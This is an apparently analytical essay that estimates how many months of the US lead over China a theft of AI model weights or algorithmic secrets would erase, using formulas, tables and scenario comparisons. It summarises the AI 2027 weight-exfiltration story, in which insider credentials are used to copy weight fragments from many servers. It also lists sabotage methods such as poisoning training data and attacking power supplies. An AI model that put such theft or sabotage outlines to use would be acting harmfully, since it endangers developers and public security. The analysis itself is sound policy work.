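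The same holds for new ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they worked out some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

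Anthropic reports a more favourable result on research judgement. Its models chose a better next step than the human researcher 64 per cent of the time. But Anthropic picked the 129 cases because the human's choice had left room for improvement, and Tom's Hardware notes that the comparison was not like for like.

The leaders' benefit from AI is large but not overwhelming. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If they judged this correctly, a team of 60 with agents is worth a team of 100 without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

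A thief would gain less than this, because it already has its own agents. OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 per cent in October. China's lag is also about seven months, so a Chinese developer that stole OpenAI's October model might have gone from roughly 23 per cent to 46 per cent. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegated. Chinese developers can also make some use of released American models without stealing them.

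A stolen current model might therefore speed up a Chinese developer's research by 10 to 30 per cent compared with using its own model. If the theft put the developer four months ahead, four months of faster work would add 0.4 to 1.2 months to that gain.

More capable models could change this. Suppose that labour limits a fraction *f* of a company's research and compute limits the rest, and that AI makes the labour *s* times as fast. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

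1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Greenblatt considers AI systems that speed up research labour tenfold. If labour limits 60 per cent of the leader's research, such a system would make that research about 2.2 times as fast. A thief short of chips has to wait longer for experiments, so labour might limit only 30 per cent of its research, and the same system would make it just under 1.4 times as fast. Both percentages are illustrative. The thief's disadvantage would shrink if AI systems became good enough at research to get much more out of each experiment.

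### How a stolen model ages

According to the Russian summary, the frontier has advanced 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year. At these rates, a model that nobody improves falls 1.2 to 1.4 points further behind each month, and would lose the recent 8-point lead over free models in six or seven months.

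The leader's own releases make the stolen model outdated even sooner. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra. A thief that stole the earlier model on its release day and needed two months to adapt it would then have had the leader's best public model for about two weeks.

Some uses of a stolen model lose less value as the model ages. A model that can find flaws in software can still find them a year later, unless defenders have already fixed them with help from newer models. But the theft affects the lead between two countries only to the extent that it changes what each would otherwise have.

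A continuing supply of algorithmic secrets does not age in the same way, because new methods replace the old ones. Better methods roughly triple effective compute each year. A thief that learned every method three months sooner than it otherwise would could get about 1.3 times as much out of its chips (the fourth root of three) for as long as the supply lasted. Counting hardware as well, frontier developers' effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, so a 1.3-fold gain would shorten the thief's lag by about 1.2 months.

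By comparison, a thief that can only run a stolen model might gain a four-month advantage at first, but this falls to zero over the next four months. The advantage averages two months over that period, so adding it up month by month gives a total of 8. The flow of secrets gives an advantage of 1.2 months for as long as it continues, so its total passes 8 after about seven months and reaches about 29 after two years.

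This comparison leaves out three things. Some methods create new abilities that a measure of effective compute does not capture, which would make the flow of stolen methods more valuable. A thief that can build on the stolen model would keep its advantage for longer than four months. To maintain the flow, the thief must keep its informants or its access to the developer's systems without being caught, while it needs to steal the model file only once.

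### When copying replaces research

A follower that can steal the leader's work has less reason to do its own. In East Germany, this effect cancelled roughly a quarter of the gain from espionage. A Chinese developer that received a stolen model better than its own would be tempted to stop its current training run and use the chips for the stolen model. If it did, its pretraining researchers would get less practice, and some might leave. If the leader then improved its security, the developer would have to go back to an older model with a weaker team.

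Nobody has measured this effect in AI. Recent test scores are weak evidence that Chinese developers have come to depend on copying. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points, compared with 9 in June. In between, US developers made distillation harder, and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling because American models now hide more of their reasoning. But the gap may also have widened because Artificial Analysis changed its tests and because Chinese companies lost access to some rented chips, which reportedly led Zhipu to delay its releases.

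The effect would probably be smaller among competing Chinese companies than it was in East Germany. A government that obtained a stolen model might give it to only one or two companies to keep the theft secret, and the others would carry on with their own research. For a single stolen model, it seems reasonable to deduct a tenth to a quarter from the months saved. The deduction should be larger for a follower that had relied on stolen secrets for years and then lost access to them.

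## Calculating how far a theft narrows the lead

A theft of weights saves *L* − *d* − *a* months, where *L* is the lag without the theft, *d* the stolen model's age and *a* the adaptation time. The follower's new lag is therefore the model's age plus the adaptation time, unless its old lag was shorter:

new lag = min(*L*, *d* + *a*)

The time saved is *L* minus the new lag, so it is never negative. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not published estimates, although most of the inputs come from published measurements.

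### One stolen model

Suppose the follower is seven months behind on public models, copies the leader's best model a month after its release, and needs two months to adapt it. The theft cuts its lag from seven months to three, saving four months, or more than half of the lead. Counting from the day the leader finished the model, about two months before release, adds two months to both *L* and *d*. The theft still saves four months, but the follower is really five months behind.

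| Case | *L* | *d* | *a* | New lag | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shorter lag to begin with | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Longer lag to begin with | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Theft on the day the leader finishes the model | 7 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Older model, slower adaptation | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The fourth row has a negative *d* because the theft comes two months before release. A new lag of zero means the thief can use the model on the day the public gets it. By then, the leader has had two more months to work on its next model.

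The formula assumes the leader improves steadily, but in practice its best model improves in jumps. A thief that finishes adapting a model just before the leader's next release is close to the leader for only a few days, while one that finishes just after starts a generation behind. The saving also depends as much on *L* as on anything the thief does.

### How the saving changes over time

The four-month saving applies on the day the thief starts using the model. If the thief can build on the model but works at 0.8 of the leader's pace, its lag grows by 0.2 months every month, from three months to seven after 20 months. Without the theft, it would have been 11 months behind by then, so it is still four months better off.

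When the two sides move at different speeds, the lag depends on how it is measured. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If the backward-looking gap is seven months and the follower works at 0.8 of the leader's pace, the forward-looking gap is 7 ÷ 0.8, or 8.75 months. At that pace, a theft that cuts the backward-looking gap by four months cuts the forward-looking gap by five.

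A steady 0.8 does not fit the record well, because China's lag has stayed near seven months since 2023. Copying probably shortens the lag while the shortage of compute lengthens it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter chip controls, describes how a developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find better methods. If a theft suddenly cut a follower's lag to three months, the follower would still have the same chips and would have fewer better models to copy, so its lag would probably drift back towards seven months.

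One way to model this drift is to let the saving shrink by a constant proportion each month, so that after *t* months it is 4 × e^(−*t*/12) months. The time constant of 12 months is a guess. If it were six months, the saving after a year would be 0.5 months, and if it were 24, the saving would be 2.4 months. The table compares the drift with two extremes, a follower that can only run the stolen model and one that builds on it and keeps the whole gain.

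| What the thief can do | At first | After 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only run the model | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build on it, but drift back for lack of compute | 4 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Build on it and keep the gain | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The middle row seems to best describe a leading Chinese developer today, because such a developer could train a successor but would have fewer chips for it than its American rivals.

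### Repeated thefts and the chance of one

In the middle row, the lag would have grown to 5.5 months a year after the first theft. A second theft at that point would bring it back to three months, saving 2.5 months, compared with four for the first. A thief that succeeded every 12 months would stay between 3 and 5.5 months behind, and its average saving would be about 2.5 months. If it could only run each model, the average would be about 0.7 months.

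Repeated theft helps a follower most when it is otherwise losing ground. At 0.8 of the leader's pace, a follower with no thefts would be 9.4 months behind after a year. A second theft would put it back at three months behind, 6.4 months closer than with no thefts. After discovering the first theft, the leader would try to prevent a second by improving its security.

An estimate for planning also has to include the chance that no theft happens. If the chance of a theft is 10 to 25 per cent a year and a theft saves the thief four months, the expected loss is 0.4 to 1 month of lead for each year of exposure. The two corrections from the previous section roughly cancel, since displaced research takes 0.4 to 1 month off the saving and better AI research assistants add 0.4 to 1.2 months. The expected loss is an average over most years, in which the leader loses nothing, and the few years with a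 theft, in which it loses over half its lead.

Commey (2026) arrives at a formula of the same form in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a paper on whether developers should withhold powerful models. In his model, an adversary gets an adequate substitute by whichever route is fastest, such as theft, distillation or its own development, and the time a route takes is the sum of the times for its steps. He also distinguishes getting a model from using it effectively.

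Commey treats the arrival times as random, with a constant monthly chance of success on each route, and adds the chances together. If a follower would take seven months on average without theft, a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft cuts this to 6.6 months, and a 25 per cent chance cuts it to 6.0. These figures are close to the result above, but partly by luck, because the constant-chance version leaves out adaptation time. It also makes a follower as likely to catch up in its first month as in its tenth, which poorly describes a company working through a long training run. Commey's benchmark gives sophisticated adversaries about 1.05 years, but he chose that number for illustration, so the measured lag is a better guide.

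### Stolen methods

For algorithmic secrets, the natural measure is effective compute. If the leader has *H* times as much hardware, efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, and the follower's methods are *m* months old, then

gap in effective compute = *H* × *g*^(*m*/12)

The United States has about five times as much high-end AI compute as China, and algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If China's methods are seven months behind, the gap in effective compute is 5 × 3^(7/12), or about 9.5-fold. Stealing every algorithmic secret, including new ones as they appeared, would cut the gap to fivefold but no further, because stolen methods don't add chips.

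The threefold figure leaves out new abilities that more compute would not have given a model, so the table also uses a deliberately high sixfold gain. Converting the gap into months assumes that frontier developers keep increasing their hardware fivefold a year, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year with the threefold gain and 30-fold with the sixfold gain.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Gap now | Gap after stealing every secret | Months behind, before and after |
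|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 9.5-fold | 5-fold | 10.0 and 7.1 |
| Sixfold | 14-fold | 5-fold | 9.4 and 5.7 |

Stealing everything therefore saves about three to four months, and stealing only part saves proportionally less. The thief gains nothing until it has trained a new model with the stolen methods, which could take several months.

The calculation implies that China should now be nine or ten months behind, two or three months more than tests show. Distillation could explain the difference, since the best guess for its effect was also about three months. But the two figures rest on different rough inputs and could agree by chance. National hardware totals are also a crude measure of what any one developer can use.

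### When AI speeds up the research

The calculations so far assume that both countries work at normal speed. If AI systems do much of the leader's research, each month of lag represents more progress. With a fourfold speed-up, a three-month lag represents the progress the leader would have made in a year without AI's help.

Suppose the leader finishes a model that makes its research four times as fast, while the follower is seven months behind and works at normal speed. A thief copies the model a month later and needs two months to adapt it. The table shows the position a year after the thief starts using the model. By then, the leader has made 60 months of normal-speed progress since finishing the model.

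| What happened | Follower's research speed | Gap in months of ordinary progress | Lag in calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1 | 52 | 13 |
| Theft, with no speed-up for the thief | 1 | 48 | 12 |
| Theft, with half the leader's speed | 2 | 36 | 9 |
| Theft, with the leader's full speed | 4 | 12 | 3 |

At half the leader's speed, the thief makes 24 months of ordinary progress in the year. The leader reached that point nine months earlier, so the lag is nine months. A stolen model that gives no speed-up saves only one month, because the leader now needs just a month to cover the four months of ordinary progress that the thief gained. A model that gives the full speed-up saves ten months, which is more than the original seven-month lag. This is consistent with the rule that a theft can never save more than *L*, because without the theft *L* would have grown to 13 months.

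A stolen model gives the thief the leader's research speed-up only if that speed-up comes from the weights, and not from the leader's internal tools, data and experienced staff. A shortage of chips also reduces the thief's speed-up. Suppose the model makes research labour ten times as fast. The leader's research as a whole speeds up fourfold if labour limits about 83 per cent of it and compute limits the rest. If labour limits only half that share of the thief's research, because the thief is short of chips, the thief's speed-up is 1.6-fold. In the example, the thief would then be about ten months behind after a year, three months closer than without the theft.

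The leader's speed may also keep rising. If a thief steals a model that gives a fourfold speed-up and takes two months to adapt it, the leader might have reached tenfold by then. None of this matters much yet, because at the speed-up of less than twofold that Anthropic reported in August, a three-month lag amounts to less than six months of ordinary progress.

### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known story of a model theft is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In mid-2026, DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is about six months behind OpenBrain, the leading American one, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. Chinese intelligence already steals secrets routinely, but it thinks it can take the weights only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. It therefore has to choose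 between stealing OpenBrain's current model, Agent-1, immediately and waiting for a better one.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, China waits until February 2027 to steal a model from OpenBrain. It takes Agent-2, which can by then triple the pace of OpenBrain's progress in methods. The attackers use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers and copy about 4 per cent of a 3-terabyte file from each. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. By August, the Chinese company DeepCent has improved the stolen model and is two months behind OpenBrain. It works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute. AI systems speed up its progress in methods 10-fold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. *AI 2027* describes the gap as "more likely to lengthen than shorten".

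These numbers are consistent. If OpenBrain's speed-up rose smoothly from 10-fold in June to 25-fold in August, it made about 33 months of ordinary progress in those two months. From February to August it would have made about 56 months of progress, and DeepCent, at half the pace, about 28. Adding the few months' gap that existed when DeepCent began using the model puts DeepCent roughly 33 months of ordinary progress behind, which matches a two-month calendar lag. In the story, the calendar lag shrinks from six months to two while the gap in ordinary progress grows more than fivefold.

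The scenario's starting point has held up fairly well. Measured lags in mid-2026 were four to nine months, and a Federal Reserve estimate put China's share of high-end compute at 14 per cent in 2025. The speed-ups were also close, at least until the summer of 2026. The estimate that stealing Agent-1 would make Chinese research nearly 50 per cent faster looks too high, because it gives DeepCent almost all of OpenBrain's own benefit, even though DeepCent has fewer chips and already has AI systems. The August figures have a similar weakness, since DeepCent gets the same tenfold speed-up that OpenBrain had in June, despite having about half its compute.

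The theft also does not account for all of the fall in the lead from six months to two. By August DeepCent is using nearly all of China's compute, and a spy was still supplying secrets until shortly before then. A government that pooled its chips could narrow the gap without stealing anything.

### Whether a theft would erase the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest claims about theft in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the race to build AI that outperforms people. He argues that stealing the algorithmic secrets would help China as much as a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He puts algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude a year, which is the roughly threefold gain used above. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build up, while at a sixfold annual gain it takes about 15 months. Seven months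 of progress gives a 1.9-fold advantage at the threefold rate and a 2.8-fold advantage at the sixfold rate.

The difference comes from his assumption that American companies would be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, which he thought they were leaking. On that view, today's lag is short because of the leaks, so it is a poor measure of what the secrets are worth. ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely allows a rough test. If that whole lag were in methods, the secrets would be worth 3.4-fold at the lower rate and 7.5-fold at the higher one. Tenfold is therefore possible, but it requires both faster progress in methods and a longer lead than the evidence supports.

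He also says that if China stole a model able to automate AI research just before AI began rapidly improving itself, "Any lead the US had would vanish." In the fourfold example, the thief is still three months behind a year later even if it gets the full speed-up, and the leader makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in three months. The lead would vanish only if adaptation took almost no time and the thief had as much compute as the leader. He argues that China may be able to outbuild the United States in data centres because it can build power plants faster. At present chips limit Chinese developers more than power does, so this looks unlikely for the next few years. He also thinks that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would have done little for China, which agrees with the calculation for a thief that can only run a model.

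Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security might slow research by 10 per cent, but argues that a national edge at 90 per cent of the speed is better than no edge. This overstates the damage from leaks, because a leader whose secrets all leaked at once would still have five times the hardware, which would give it a lead of about seven months.

In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, Greenblatt expected the United States and China to be roughly equal except in compute, based on which models he thought rivals would steal. He thought a rival could easily steal a system that makes research labour ten times as fast, and would probably steal one that outperforms top human experts. He expected security to be good enough to prevent theft by the time AI was very superhuman. He likewise expected the United States to steal from China if China were ahead.

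His exception for compute is very large. By the conversion used for stolen methods, a fivefold hardware gap equals about seven months, the whole of the present lag. So even if he is right that both sides will hold the same models for a time, the side with fewer chips would tend to fall behind again. He draws a similar conclusion and recommends that export controls cover the chips used to run models as well as those needed for large training runs. His prediction of rough equality also depends on a short adaptation time. If the stolen models are one month old, cutting the adaptation time *a* from two months to two weeks would cut the lag from three months to 1.5.

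Theft will save more time if American policy lengthens the lead. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation. It has an interest in both measures because its models compete with China's. It cites a study's estimate that under tighter controls America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If China's methods were also seven months old, America would have 21 times as much effective compute, a lead of about 13 months, which is at the lower end of Anthropic's range. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, a theft like the one in the central case would save 9 to 21 months instead of 4.

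### What theft means for the case for racing

Some researchers use theft as an argument against trying to win a race at all. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a US project to build artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would be self-defeating if rivals used its stolen research to keep pace. Rivals who couldn't steal the research might instead attack the project to stop it.

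The calculations support part of this. One theft can cancel half of a very expensive lead, and more spending by the leader makes the stolen model better. But one theft isn't enough to keep pace, and even a rival that stole a model every year would still be 3 to 5.5 months behind. If AI were speeding up the leader's research, that lag would equal more months of progress at the ordinary pace. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and they think such an advantage requires extremely rapid progress. If progress were that rapid, a three-month lag could be decisive, so a project that suffered some thefts could still win.

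The dilemma is stronger as a claim about risk. A leader that cannot tell whether a rival has its latest model has to plan for the possibility that its lead is only a month or two, and may cut safety work to stay ahead. Rivals cannot be sure of the leader's progress either, which gives them a reason to act early. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that winning would allow a country to dominate the losers completely. If they are right, a lead of some months is worth less, and so is narrowing it by theft.

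In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat espionage mainly as preparation for sabotage. A state that learns the details of a rival's project can corrupt its training data, damage its chips or attack its data centres' power supply. They argue that states will do this rather than accept a large disadvantage, and that the threat will deter attempts to gain an AI monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

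Sabotage narrows the lead by slowing the leader instead of advancing the follower. Stopping the leader's work for four months narrows the gap as much as theft does in the central case, as long as the follower's own research continues. Sabotage requires no spare chips or adaptation time, and unlike theft, it can put the follower ahead. It also becomes more effective as research speeds up. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year, so the leader would then lose ten months of ordinary progress in a one-month stoppage.

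Sabotage also has limits. A developer that keeps backup copies of its model could resume quickly after an attack on one site. A follower that learns from the leader's releases would also slow down a little when the leader did. In *AI 2027*, the United States retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious damage because China has isolated its main data centre. The scenario is fictional, but it shows that informed forecasters disagree about how easy sabotage would be. It is also unclear how large a disadvantage a state would tolerate. China has lived with its present lag for years, but the same lag would matter much more if research ran ten times as fast.

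### Common errors

Published estimates and debates about theft often go wrong in one of the following ways.

- Counting a saving twice. Taking three months off China's lag for distillation and then four for a theft would wrongly give parity, because the seven months already reflect distillation. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper from an advocacy group, argues that the American lead might be far larger than seven months without distillation. If it is right, and the true figure is ten, a theft after distillation had stopped would save seven months.
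- Treating one theft as lasting parity. In the central case the thief never reaches parity, and if it drifts back for lack of compute it loses nearly two thirds of the gain within a year.
- Adding the savings from weights and secrets. The stolen model already contains much of what the newest methods achieve, so the two savings overlap.
- Describing a loss of months as a loss of years. Gekker and colleagues say that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", and the summary of RAND's 2026 report says that theft of methods could compress years of progress. A follower seven months behind cannot save years. A country with no strong AI industry could, and so could a close follower if the years are years of ordinary progress at a time when AI has made research much faster.
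- Mixing two starting points. An analyst who measures the lag from a model's release and its age from the day the leader finished it will understate the saving by about two months.
- Quoting the result of a successful theft as the expected loss. Four months is what the leader loses if the theft happens and goes well for the thief, and the yearly chance of that is probably no more than one in four.
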